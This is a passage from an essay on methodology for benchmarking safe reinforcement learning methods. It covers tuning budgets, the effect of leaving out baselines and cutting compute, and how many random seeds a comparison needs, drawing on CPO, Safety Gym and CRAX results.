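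CPO brought the cost close to the limit and held it there. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end but exceeded it during training, with a spike when the four-legged robot learned to run. CPO's better control did not reduce its reward. However, Achiam and colleagues had tried only two step sizes for the Lagrangian weight, 0.001 and 0.01. They reported the better one, 0.01, and could not tell whether a larger step would have done better still. Given what Stooke and colleagues later found about larger steps, a wider search might have reduced the spikes, though perhaps with some loss of reward.

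Two years later Ray and colleagues ran CPO on the 18 constrained tasks of Safety Gym with three seeds per task. Achiam, one of the three researchers, was also first author of the CPO paper, so the team had no obvious motive to make CPO look bad. The table gives their averages relative to plain PPO, so PPO scores 1 on every measure. Return is the final reward. Violation is the amount by which the final cost exceeds the limit of 25. Cost rate is the total cost during training divided by the number of training steps.

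| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO's violation was 59% of PPO's, compared with less than 3% for either Lagrangian method. Ray and colleagues called CPO's poor performance surprising and noted that it contradicted the 2017 result. CPO's cost rate, about two and a half times that of the Lagrangian methods, contradicts that result most directly, because CPO's main attraction was safety throughout training.

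Later results from Gronauer's suite and GUARD also favoured Lagrangian methods over CPO. In 2020, Stooke and colleagues, again including Achiam, cited the Safety Gym results and built on the Lagrangian method to try to improve safety during training.

### Reward and safety in the 2019 results

The Lagrangian methods kept much closer to the limit than CPO but earned far less reward. Under Ray and colleagues' rule that any agent within the limit ranks above any agent over it, CPO's extra reward does not improve its ranking. A user who can tolerate some excess cost would want to know whether CPO earns more reward than a Lagrangian method at the same cost. The table does not show this directly, because each method ran with only one limit.

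A rough calculation helps. Suppose a user has the trained policies from TRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian and picks one at random before each episode, choosing TRPO 51.6% of the time. Average reward and cost mix in the same proportions, so the violation is about

0.484 × 0.018 + 0.516 × 1.132 = 0.593,

the same as CPO's. The return is about

0.484 × 0.331 + 0.516 × 1.094 = 0.725.

CPO's return was 0.784. A user could therefore get most of its reward advantage over TRPO-Lagrangian by running an unsafe policy half the time. The remaining 0.06 may be a real merit of CPO, but the averages come from three seeds per task and have no error bars.

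The averages also combine very different robots. With the simplest robot, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 57% of PPO's reward with a violation of 0.014, while CPO matched PPO's reward with a violation of 0.353. With the four-legged robot, the two Lagrangian methods earned 0% and 5% of PPO's reward, so a motionless robot would have done about as well. CPO's violation there was 1.065, slightly worse than PPO's, even though PPO ignores cost. The four-legged results provide little support for the Lagrangian methods, but the simplest robot's results show that CPO missed limits that TRPO-Lagrangian nearly met while still earning a useful reward.

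It is less clear why the ranking changed. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO's updates and inferred that their tasks were harder than the earlier ones. They also left out the failure predictor. That probably doesn't explain everything, because CPO had come close to meeting its limits without the predictor in 2017, but the predictor might have mattered more on harder tasks. Four of the five 2017 comparisons mainly measured safety by the cost plus the predictor's estimate, whereas the 2019 comparison used the cost alone. Ray and colleagues also tuned each class of algorithm by hand to reach "reasonable performance", and warned that the results might not be the best that each could do. They did not report how many settings they tried for CPO.

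### Ordinary settings in CRAX

Both studies concentrated on the part of a method that handles cost. Tomilin and colleagues also tested ordinary settings, including the bound on PPO's updates that reversed a ranking on the box-pushing task. Their default values came from a library for unconstrained walking and running, so they varied the settings one at a time on three CRAX tasks, with three seeds per value.

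That bound is PPO's clip setting, ε. PPO divides the probability of each action under the new policy by its probability under the old one. Once this ratio moves outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, moving it further in the same direction brings no benefit in that update. Lowering ε from 0.3 to 0.1 therefore narrows the range from 0.7–1.3 to 0.9–1.1 and makes the policy change more gradually. The table shows how ε and two other ordinary settings affect reward in the easiest version of the box-pushing task. The entropy weight sets the size of a bonus for varied actions, which encourages exploration.

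| Change from the defaults | PPO-Lagrangian | PPOPID | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Clip from 0.3 to 0.1 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | Has no clip |
| Entropy weight from 0.005 to 0.02 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 29.3 |
| Entropy weight from 0.005 to 0 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 53.5 |
| Learning rate doubled | 51.4 | 58.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 |

Lowering the clip put the other three methods about 30 points ahead of FOCOPS. Average costs across the table were between 21.1 and 26.4, so the methods did not gain reward by far exceeding the limit of 25. However, only PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit at the lower clip, as PPOPID averaged 25.1 and P3O 25.9.

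The entropy results show that giving every method the same settings can still favor some of them. Raising the entropy weight more than doubled the reward of three methods and cut that of FOCOPS by two fifths. Removing it nearly eliminated the rewards of the same three methods and slightly improved that of FOCOPS. A team could truthfully report using one entropy weight for all methods, even though its choice of weight would have determined which method came first.

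FOCOPS improved with tuning too. In longer training runs, lowering the weight it places on staying close to the old policy raised its reward to 71.2, with a cost of 24.0. That reward is still about ten points below the other three. But in both searches the best value was the lowest that Tomilin and colleagues tried, so neither had clearly reached the optimum, and the order could change again.

Lower clipping also helped PPO-Lagrangian on the other two tasks in the sweep. Its reward rose from 33.9 to 37.2 when steering to goals and from 38.0 to 108.7 when reaching with an arm, and it stayed within the limit on both. With the defaults, FOCOPS earned 36.8 and 112.9 on these tasks. In CRAX's main results, which used the defaults, FOCOPS did best on the sweep's three tasks. Much of its large lead there probably comes from a default clip setting that lowered the other methods' rewards.

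Changing the step size for λ had a much smaller effect on PPO-Lagrangian. On the pushing task, step sizes of 3, 10 and 30 gave rewards of 32.1, 39.4 and 23.7. Tuning only the safety part of this baseline, as Achiam and colleagues did with theirs, would have missed most of the available improvement.

### The best of ten settings

Trying many settings improves a reported score even when the settings make no difference. Suppose a new method has ten settings, all exactly as good as the baseline. Each run's score is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The team runs each setting once and reports the best score, but runs the baseline only once.

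The baseline's expected score is μ. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution has an expected value of μ + 1.54σ, so the new method appears 1.54 standard deviations better. If the team averages each setting and the baseline over five seeds, the standard deviation of each average is σ/√5, or 0.447σ, and the apparent advantage falls to 1.54 × 0.447σ = 0.69σ.

In safe RL, reporting the best of several settings can make a method look much safer than it is. On the wheeled-robot task that Zhang and colleagues used, PPO-Lagrangian's share of episodes over the limit had a spread of 22.6 percentage points across seeds. If that spread is the standard deviation of one run, the best of ten identical settings, each run once, would appear about 35 points safer than a baseline run once. Five seeds per setting would reduce the apparent gap to about 16 points.

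Extra seeds make the false advantage smaller but no less frequent. The ten settings and the baseline are 11 draws from the same distribution, so the new method has a ten in 11 chance of producing the best result, however many seeds each average includes.

A better solution is to choose the setting with one group of seeds and report results from another. Fresh runs of the chosen setting have an expected score of μ, so the false advantage disappears. This takes 15 runs (ten trial runs and five fresh ones), whereas running all ten settings with five seeds each takes 50 and still leaves an expected advantage of 0.69σ.

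With safety methods, a lucky run can also make an unsafe setting look safe. Suppose ten settings all have a true average cost one standard deviation above the limit. A single run of each has a 16% chance of finishing below the limit, so there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten will. The team could then choose that setting and report it as safe. Averaging each setting over five seeds reduces the 82% to 12%, and fresh runs of the chosen setting would usually expose the mistake.

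Testing on fresh seeds removes only the advantage a method got from luck. In CRAX, the rise from 25 to 81 with tuning was far too large and too consistent across methods to be luck. If a new method gets that kind of tuning and its baselines don't, it will keep its advantage no matter how many new seeds are used.

### Equal tuning budgets

The usual remedy is to give every method the same tuning budget. Eimer and colleagues recommend this, along with using the same tuning procedure for all methods and explaining any differences. They also advise teams to aim for the best possible performance from every method they run, including the baselines. Search ranges should include each method's default values and be wide enough to contain the best values. A best value at the edge of its range, like the larger step size in the 2017 CPO study or the lowest clip in CRAX, is a sign that the search should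 continue.

They also suggest giving a simple baseline more resources, such as two, four or ten times as much. In safe RL, a team could let PPO-Lagrangian try four times as many settings as the new method. If the baseline then catches up, the new method's benefit is that it needs less tuning, which may still be useful but is a different claim from better performance.

For readers to check that budgets were equal, a paper needs to give, for each method:

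- the settings searched and the range of each
- the number of combinations tried, with the seeds and training steps for each
- the tasks used for tuning, and whether the team chose settings separately for each task
- the rule for picking the winner, such as the highest reward among settings with cost below the limit
- whether the reported runs used fresh seeds

The count should include trials run by hand during development. A team may have tried dozens of versions of its method before the official search began, and leaving these out makes the budgets look equal when they are not. The unit of the budget also matters, because trials of different methods can take different amounts of time. In CRAX, a 500-million-step run on the reaching task took 13 minutes with PPO and 41 minutes with SAC. Ten trials each would be equal in number, but PPO could complete about 30 in the time SAC needs for ten.

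One objection to equal tuning budgets is that they favour methods with few settings. If each setting has three values to try, nine runs cover every combination of two settings but less than 4% of the 243 combinations of five. In CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian has two settings of its own and FOCOPS has five. A small equal budget could therefore make FOCOPS look worse than it would if someone who knew how to tune it chose its settings.

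Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, treat this effect as desirable. They deliberately reward methods that are easier to tune by fixing the tuning budget in their benchmark of training speed. Users have to tune a method before they can benefit from it, so difficulty of tuning is a real disadvantage. The argument is even stronger for safety methods outside a simulator, where every badly tuned trial can do harm.

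But a comparison with a fixed tuning budget also depends on the search ranges. In Dahl and colleagues' experiments, methods that adapt their own step sizes scored higher than those that don't, in large part because good ranges were harder to construct for the non-adaptive methods. A result like that may change once someone publishes a better range, and later users can copy good settings without repeating the search. So an equal-budget comparison shows which method is best after a given amount of tuning within given ranges, but not which is best when experts have tuned all of them well. Reporting the best result after 5, 10, 20 and 40 trials would let readers see whether a method with many settings was still catching up when the budget ran out.

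Who tunes the baselines also matters. Dahl and colleagues point out that the paper introducing a method is usually the main source of evidence for it, and that its authors have a conflict of interest if they control the baselines. They propose a common competition in which each team submits and tunes its own method. A single team can get part of the benefit by asking a baseline's authors to suggest search ranges before it runs the comparison.

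### Copied numbers and different code

A team can avoid tuning a baseline by copying its score from an earlier paper. This saves computing time and helps fairness, because the researchers who developed the baseline had every reason to tune it well. But the copied score is comparable only if both papers used the same task, limit, code and length of training, and they seldom match on all four.

Stooke and colleagues ran the ordinary Lagrangian method themselves, with the same policy network as their own method, so the difference between the two results is informative. They also claimed a new state of the art over Ray and colleagues' published 2019 benchmarks, but that comparison is doubtful. Their policies had a form of memory that the 2019 policies lacked, and the experiment behind the claim, with the four-legged robot, used a cost limit of 50, twice the 2019 limit. Either change could account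 for some of the improvement.

Two implementations with the same name can also behave differently. Ray and colleagues' version of PPO stops an update early when the policy has moved too far, instead of using other safeguards common in PPO code. In the ant comparison between CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, the two versions of PPO-Lagrangian began with rewards of about −10 and −175. The CRAX code squashes each action into the permitted range before calculating the penalty for effort. The Safety-Gymnasium code penalises the raw action, so large random actions at the start of training incur large penalties. The difference disappeared as training went on, but it would still have affected the average reward over training.

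Scores for the same method can differ even within one paper. With default settings and 500 million training steps, FOCOPS scored 52.8 on the easiest pushing task in CRAX's three-seed sweep and 64.3 in its ten-seed main results. A team that copied the lower figure could claim a 20% improvement with a method that was no better than FOCOPS.

Benchmark suites also change, so Eimer and colleagues advise researchers to use the latest version and record which one they used. The version of the baseline code is worth recording too. A team can then rerun the baseline on the version and task from the original paper and report the published score beside its own. If its score falls well short of the published one, the team should find out why before reporting that its new method beat that baseline.

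## When computing cost justifies leaving a method out

Even a team that picks the right baselines and tunes them well has to pay for the runs. The number of training runs in a comparison is

runs = methods × tasks × seeds × settings tried.

CRAX's main results cover eight methods on 24 tasks with ten seeds, a total of 1,920 runs before any tuning. A smaller comparison of four methods on six tasks with three seeds takes 72 runs. Trying ten settings per method on every task and seed would raise these totals to 19,200 and 720.

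If all runs take equally long, leaving out half the methods saves as much computation as leaving out half the tasks or half the seeds. Any of these cuts is a compute exclusion if a team makes it because the runs would take too much computation. Whether the exclusion is sound depends on how much computation the missing runs needed and how likely they were to change the result.

### Exclusions in published comparisons

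Ray and colleagues called training on all 18 constrained Safety Gym tasks with several seeds "computationally taxing" and proposed a set of six for groups with limited budgets. Four of the six use the simplest robot, one uses the wheeled robot and one uses the four-legged robot. They trained the four-legged robot for 100 million steps per run and the other two for 10 million, so one seed of one method takes 720 million steps on the full set and 150 million on the short one, or 79% fewer.

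Their own results show what the shorter list changes. As before, PPO scores 1 on both measures.

| Method | Return, 18 tasks | Return, 6 tasks | Violation, 18 tasks | Violation, 6 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.211 | 1.132 | 1.03 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 1.021 | 0.593 | 0.573 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.026 | 0.056 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.565 | 0.018 | 0.025 |

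The five methods rank in the same order on violation whether they are tested on the full list of tasks or the short one, but their rewards relative to PPO change. On the short list, CPO goes from 22% below PPO to 2% above it, and TRPO-Lagrangian goes from a third of PPO's reward to more than half. Only one of the six tasks on the short list has the higher density of obstacles, so the list understates how much reward is lost in exchange for safety. Leaving out the other tasks is still fairly reasonable, because the suite's designers fixed the list and a team that adopts it cannot drop tasks after seeing its own results.

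Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used fewer random seeds instead. A shield is a program that restricts an agent's actions to keep it safe. Theirs computes, for every state, an upper bound on the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state, and allows only choices that keep the overall probability below a set limit. They tested it on small problems, such as crossing a bridge over lava on a 20-by-20 grid, with limits between 0.1% and 5%. The shielded agent stayed safe throughout training and clearly outperformed PPO-Lagrangian and CPO.

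Since the two baselines seemed to struggle with such strict bounds, the team added a comparison with the bound loosened to 50%. This test was the most favorable to the baselines but had the fewest runs, three instead of the usual ten, "due to compute constraints". CPO now came close to the best policy on the two tasks with published curves, though it learned much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian failed to converge on either task.

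The saving looks small, because at a million steps per run, seven more runs of each baseline would have taken 14 million steps per task, fewer than two runs of Safety Gym's simplest robot. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give no running times, so a reader can't tell how much of a burden this was. They started λ, PPO-Lagrangian's weight on cost, at 10 in every experiment, and a different starting value might have been more useful than more seeds. OmniSafe's documentation warns that a large starting value can leave an agent with little reward, and CRAX starts λ at zero.

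CRAX leaves out multi-agent methods and model-based methods, which learn to predict their environment and use the predictions to plan or train. Tomilin and colleagues list both as future work and don't give computation as the reason. HASARD includes only PPO-based methods in its main results so that differences between base algorithms aren't mistaken for differences between safety techniques. Tomilin and colleagues ran TRPO versions separately, and these met the limits but earned less reward.

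*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) describes shielding methods as complementary to its own model-free method, and says that they usually need accurate models of the environment and "can be costly". The need for a model is the stronger reason for leaving shielding out, because a shield that depends on an accurate model can't run without one, however much compute is available.

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) trains image classifiers by reinforcement learning to make them harder to attack. Training on CIFAR-10, a small image collection, took about 300 minutes, compared with 20 for ordinary training. The team did not complete runs on the larger Places-365 collection because they would have needed "multiple weeks on a single A100", a data-centre graphics processor. This estimate is useful to anyone thinking of adopting the new method, but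 nobody yet knows whether its benefit carries over to the larger collection.

### How omissions change the winner

If eight methods are equally good, each has a one in eight chance of coming first. Leaving out four of a new method's rivals doubles its chance to one in four without making it any better.

Leaving baselines out can also make a good method look like the best one. Suppose a new method is second best of eight, and the team picks three of the other seven at random as baselines. The new method ranks first if the best method is among the four left out, which has a probability of 4/7, or 57%. A third-best method ranks first if both better methods are left out, which has a probability of 4/7 × 3/6, or 29%. These figures are for scores without noise.

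CRAX's published scores show how much leaving methods out can change a comparison. In the full comparison, PPO-Lagrangian won two of the 24 results and PPOPID won one. If the paper had included only PPO, PPOCost, PPO-Lagrangian and PPOPID, PPO-Lagrangian would have won 13 and PPOPID five. PPO-Lagrangian would have looked like the clear leader, even though every number was correct.

*SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a suite of planning and scheduling problems, reports nearly identical training times for TRPO-Lagrangian, CPO and CRPO, with P3O only slightly slower. A team that has the computing power to train one of these methods can usually train another, at least with default settings, so computation would be a poor reason to leave one out.

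### Judging a compute exclusion

A method can take a lot of computing to train, tune or use. Model-based methods, for example, are slow to train. *PIGDreamer* (2025) reports average training times of 18 to 48 hours per run for six of them on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks. SafeDreamer, one of the better known, averaged 27.5 hours. At that rate, 24 tasks with ten seeds each would take 6,600 hours, or 275 days on one machine, so it is reasonable to leave SafeDreamer out of a comparison that size.

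Needing a lot of compute for tuning is a weaker reason to leave a method out. The team can give the method the same amount of tuning compute as the others and report that it might do better with more.

Some methods need extra computation for every action. For example, *Safe Score Matching* (2026) proposes a policy that builds each action in five successive steps. A robot that must react within milliseconds may not have time for this. But researchers can still run the method in a simulator, and they should report this limitation alongside reward and cost.

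Ratios can make the computing burden look larger than it is. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that its safeguards at least quadrupled computation time on a pendulum task. A pendulum is one of the simplest systems to simulate, so four times the usual time may still be short. An estimate in hours on named hardware is much more informative than a ratio.

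A team should also estimate a method's running time on its own machine. *Deep SPI* (2025) measured about 17 minutes per run for PPO and 62 for its own method on Atari games. It also quotes roughly 40 hours for SAC from an earlier paper that used different hardware, which would make SAC about 140 times slower than PPO. When Tomilin and colleagues ran both on the same processor in CRAX, SAC was about three times slower. The different tasks may explain part of the gap, but a team that relied on the borrowed figure might rule out a method it could easily have run.

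The new method's own computation has to be counted the same way. *SafeExplorer* (2026) uses a separate recovery policy that takes over when the robot is in trouble. The main training budget for a simulated ant is 8 million steps, but training the recovery policy took another 3 million, and the ant fell 17,723 times before that policy was ready. For the half-cheetah, the figures are 8 million and 5 million steps. The paper reports this earlier training separately from the main budget, so a reader can add the two. A baseline with the same total would get 11 million steps on the ant and 13 million on the half-cheetah.

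In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) first train a backup policy that can always bring the system back to safety, then a second policy that may act only where the backup would still work. The total compute should likewise include both phases. They argue against older methods with formal guarantees partly because constructing and checking the required safe region scales poorly as the number of variables describing the system grows. That is a good reason to leave such a method out of a test on a ten-variable quadrotor, but not out of a test on a simple vehicle.

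A method that takes too long to run in the full comparison can often be run on fewer tasks. Running SafeDreamer on six tasks with three seeds would take 495 hours, or about three weeks on one machine, while two tasks with the same number of seeds would take a week. Tomilin and colleagues left SAC-Lagrangian out of CRAX's main comparison but ran it on four tasks. It met the cost limit on all four, and on the low-ceiling task it earned 4,988, compared with 2,719 for PPO-Lagrangian. No constrained method in the main results earned as much on that task.

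Leaving out a method does the most damage when that method was likely to win. In 2019, Ray and colleagues considered model-based methods especially promising because model-free methods have to keep having accidents to learn about them. Later results partly support this. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) reports that SafeDreamer, a model-based method, kept safety violations very low on some tasks but failed entirely on goal tasks with an ant and a four-legged robot, where model-free methods learned successfully. A comparison on a wheeled robot that omits SafeDreamer may well be missing the safest method, but the omission probably matters much less on the four-legged robot.

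### Matched budgets

A team can give every method the same amount of computation instead of leaving out a method that needs a lot of it. The team first picks a unit, such as simulated steps, hours on a particular processor or money. It then counts everything each method uses, including pretraining and tuning, and stops each one when it reaches the limit. Repeating the comparison with a higher limit shows whether a slow method was catching up.

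A method's advantage can be much larger in environment steps than in training time. On a quadrotor task, *Safe Score Matching* needed between a sixth and a quarter of the steps of two rivals, but 40% of the training time of the faster one (one hour against 2.5). Steps are the better unit if each one will eventually happen on a real robot, and hours are better if all the training takes place in a simulator.

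Equal steps don't mean equal learning either, because SAC goes back to old experience. In CRAX, it collects 2,048 new steps at a time and then makes 32 updates on 1,024 stored steps each, so it uses each step

32 × 1,024 / 2,048 = 16

times on average. Tomilin and colleagues report this ratio along with the common budget of 500 million steps. Without it, a reader would not know how much computation SAC spent on each step.

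A matched budget can also be unfair to a method designed for a larger one. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ways of training language models to reason safely about harmful requests. One baseline, SafeChain, originally used 40,000 training examples, but the paper trains it on 1,000 to match the others. This tests which method works best with 1,000 examples, not whether the new method beats SafeChain with its original 40,000. Someone who already has those 40,000 examples would want both results, so the paper would be more useful if it reported SafeChain at both sizes.

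### Performance plotted against computation

Plotting results against computing budget lets readers compare methods at many budgets instead of at a single matched one. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2023) lists computing budgets among the causes of false findings, because a group with plenty of computation can tune its preferred method until comparisons with other methods mean little. It cites Dodge and colleagues (2019), who proposed reporting the best result a team should expect after each number of tuning trials. Evaluators of language model agents now often plot success against money spent per task for the same reason.

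Let F(v) be the probability that one trial, with randomly chosen settings, scores v or less. The best of n independent trials scores v or less only if all n do, which has probability F(v)ⁿ.

Suppose method A scores 60 whatever its settings. Method B scores 80 with one setting in ten and 40 with the rest. The expected best score for B after n trials is

80 − 40 × 0.9ⁿ,

which is 44 after one trial, 56 after five, 61 after seven and 75 after 20. B overtakes A at the seventh trial. If each trial of B takes four hours, B becomes the better choice after 28 hours of tuning. A paper with a ten-hour budget would correctly find A better, and one with a 100-hour budget would correctly find B better. Plotting both curves against hours lets readers look up the answer for their own budget.

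Learning curves show how the length of a training run can affect a comparison. Tomilin and colleagues measure how early a method earns its reward by averaging its reward over all of training and dividing by the best final reward of any constrained method on the task. On CRAX's easiest level, P3O averages 0.59, PPO-Lagrangian 0.51 and PPOPID 0.48. P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, so a team that could only do short runs would probably rate it more highly. P3O also exceeded the cost limit the most during training on five of the eight tasks.

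### Smaller tests, released runs and disclosure

When a team lacks the compute for the full test, it can use a smaller task or model. In language model training, the compute-heavy baseline is often PPO. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO saves memory and computation by omitting the critic, and DPO learns from a fixed set of preferences without generating new answers. A group that can't fit PPO's two networks in memory for a large model may be able to run all three methods on a small one.

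The ranking of methods may change between a small test and a large one, as it did when SafeDreamer went from simple robots to an ant robot. Running the less compute-intensive methods at both sizes gives some warning of this. If their order changes, the small test is weak evidence of how the missing method would rank in the large one.

Reusing published runs saves more computing than any of these cuts. A team that publishes a comparison can release the reward and cost curves for each seed, the settings, the code version and the trained policies. The next team reruns a baseline on one or two tasks to check that its setup gives the same results, then trains only its own method. Adding a ninth method to CRAX's eight would take 240 runs instead of 2,160. The saving disappears if the new team changes the cost limit, because it then has to retrain the baselines.

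If a method still has to be left out, the paper can name it, estimate the computation it needed, describe any smaller test and say which way the omission probably biases the result. For example, a paper could write, "We did not run SafeDreamer on all tasks because one run takes about 28 hours on our machine. In three runs on the simplest task, it had a lower safety cost than our method, so we do not claim to be the safest." *Learning When to Act* (2026) does part of this for seeds. It used three seeds for some comparisons and one for most others, including most baselines, and it states which results come from one seed.

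### Exclusions that faster simulation removes

On three tasks in both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, CRAX peaked at 340,000 to about a million steps per second, while Safety-Gymnasium levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 on the same hardware. Tomilin and colleagues report that their full evaluation takes two weeks on one H100, a high-end graphics processor, and would take close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium. They describe the evaluation as "hundreds" of runs, but multiplication gives 1,920. The ratio between the two durations, about 26 to one, is therefore safer to rely on than either duration.

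PPO needed 13 minutes for a 500-million-step run on the arm-reaching task. At that speed, the 72-run comparison from the start of this section would take less than 16 hours. Computing time therefore hardly justifies using only three seeds, or only six tasks, for PPO-based methods on simulated robots, provided the team can get such a processor. SAC-Lagrangian takes longer, but at 41 minutes per run it could complete all 24 tasks with ten seeds in about a week, which is feasible for a team that has just spent two weeks on the other methods.

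Faster simulation helps model-based methods less if they spend most of their time learning the model. It can even make other methods look slower by comparison. *SHAPO* (2026) adds a calculation to each policy update, which raises the update time from 4 to 5.5 seconds. On Safety-Gymnasium the increase hardly matters, because collecting experience takes most of the training time. In a simulator a hundred times faster, updates would take a much larger share of that time, and the added calculation could noticeably lengthen training.

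CRAX's physics engine doesn't yet support some kinds of collision, so a team that needs them has to use a slower simulator. Experiments on real robots can't be sped up. By *SafeExplorer*'s conversion, 8 million steps would take about 111 hours of robot time, so ten seeds would take one robot 46 days of continuous running, not counting time lost to falls.

### Whether every baseline should be compulsory

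Reviewers can easily ask for one more baseline, but the group that has to run it may not be able to afford it. If papers must test every recent method on a full benchmark suite to be published, well-funded laboratories will decide which safety methods the field hears about. There is also no natural limit to what reviewers can request. *What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates that defending a two-point gain in the kind of language model training it studies takes about a hundred seeds per method, which very few university groups could afford. A good idea may be worth more to the field than a minor one, even if it was tested on three tasks instead of 24.

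However, if the missing baseline would have won, a reader who chooses the wrong safety method is harmed just as much when the baseline was left out for lack of money as when it was left out for any other reason. Lower standards for small groups could also hurt those groups, since readers would learn to discount their results. Well-funded groups also benefit from weak comparisons, because they can tune their own method heavily and run the baselines on default settings. Gundersen and colleagues recommend giving every method in a comparison the same tuning and computing resources, which limits that advantage without requiring a large total budget.

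Much of the dispute can be resolved by making the required comparisons depend on the claim. A group that says its method beats PPO-Lagrangian on six navigation tasks needs to run PPO-Lagrangian and an unconstrained baseline on those tasks. To claim the best safe method available, a group needs to compare against the strongest rivals, including those that are expensive to run, or at least include a small test of each. Small groups can still publish under this rule, though they may lose attention to laboratories that can pay for the experiments a broader claim requires.

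Cheaper methods and shared results would narrow that gap. *PS-PPO* (2026) reduces the computation and memory needed to train language models with PPO, and suggests that this may open such training to "academic and resource-constrained groups". Two weeks on an H100 is 336 hours, or about $1,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Many groups could afford that for a final comparison, but not for every experiment leading up to it. Better-funded groups could help most by releasing their baseline runs, because they have usually paid for them already.

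## How many random seeds a comparison needs

A team can save computing by running fewer seeds, and readers may not notice this as easily as a missing task or baseline, because a learning curve averaged over three runs looks much like one averaged over thirty. In *AdaStop*, Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) counted runs in the 18 deep reinforcement learning papers at ICML 2022 that used MuJoCo, a standard robot simulator. Eleven used three to five runs, and only three used more than ten. Whether five runs are enough depends on how much results vary between runs and how small a difference the comparison has to detect.

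### Why runs differ and what an interval covers

In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare a learning algorithm to a subspecies of lab rat and each trained agent to one animal. Agents start with different random weights. Each agent's actions also determine what it sees next, so an early lucky move can affect everything it learns afterwards.

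Fixing the seed can make a run repeatable. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, reran six training runs on a laptop processor and got bit-for-bit identical weights. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, point out that a fixed seed may not remove all the randomness on graphics processors. They also object to fixed seeds as a cure for unreliable results, because a repeatable run can still be lucky.

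A confidence interval over seeds measures how far luck could have moved an average. If a team repeated its whole experiment many times with new seeds and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. For n runs with mean x̄ and standard deviation s, the usual interval is

x̄ ± t · s/√n,

where the multiplier t is 12.7 for two runs, 4.3 for three, 2.8 for five and 2.1 for twenty. It is large for small n because a few runs give a poor estimate of s.

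In the wheeled-robot case, Zhang and colleagues' violation rates had spreads of 22.6 points for PPO-Lagrangian and 13.9 for the new method over five seeds. If these are standard deviations between runs, the standard error of the 30-point difference is

√(22.6²/5 + 13.9²/5) ≈ 11.9 points,

and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 59 points. The new method probably did help on that task, but five seeds leave the size of the improvement almost unknown.

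The interval measures only random variation in training on that task, with those settings and that code, so it does not show whether a baseline was badly tuned.

### Findings from 2017 to 2021

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained TRPO ten times on a simulated half-cheetah, changing only the seed. They split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a t-test on them gave p = 0.0016. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so in some splits the groups will differ a lot by chance. The experiment shows that results from five seeds can be badly misleading, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

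Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often tests find a difference where none exists. They first ran one implementation of the algorithm DDPG as if it were two algorithms, with five seeds each, and found a "significant" difference (p = 0.031). They then took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups at random and tested for a difference. A test at the 5% level should give a false alarm 5% of the time. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test (which allows unequal spreads) gave slightly more than 5%, and the bootstrap (which builds an interval by resampling the observed runs many times) gave about 10%. Colas and colleagues advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) extended this work to more tests.

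Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small samples of runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. The median score across games, which papers customarily reported, varied so much between samples that estimating it reliably took 50 to 100 runs. In one pair of algorithms, the one with the lower published score may be the better one.

One proposed remedy for papers with few runs is the interquartile mean. This method puts the scores from all tasks on a common scale, pools them, discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. With five runs on each of eight tasks, there are 40 scores, so it drops the ten lowest and ten highest and averages the other 20. The interquartile mean has a much narrower confidence interval than the median, and one extreme score hardly affects it.

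The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results, and for a safety method the lowest quarter may contain the runs that matter most. If one run in five fails completely, it can drop every failure. It suits a comparison of typical reward, but a paper that uses it should also show the individual runs.

### The measurement in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues used CRAX's speed to measure how intervals narrow in safe RL as seeds are added. They trained all eight methods 20 times on the easiest level of each of the eight tasks, for a total of 1,280 runs. Averaged over tasks, methods, reward and cost, the half-width of the 95% interval (the distance from the average to either end) was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. It shrank slowly after that, so their main results use ten seeds.

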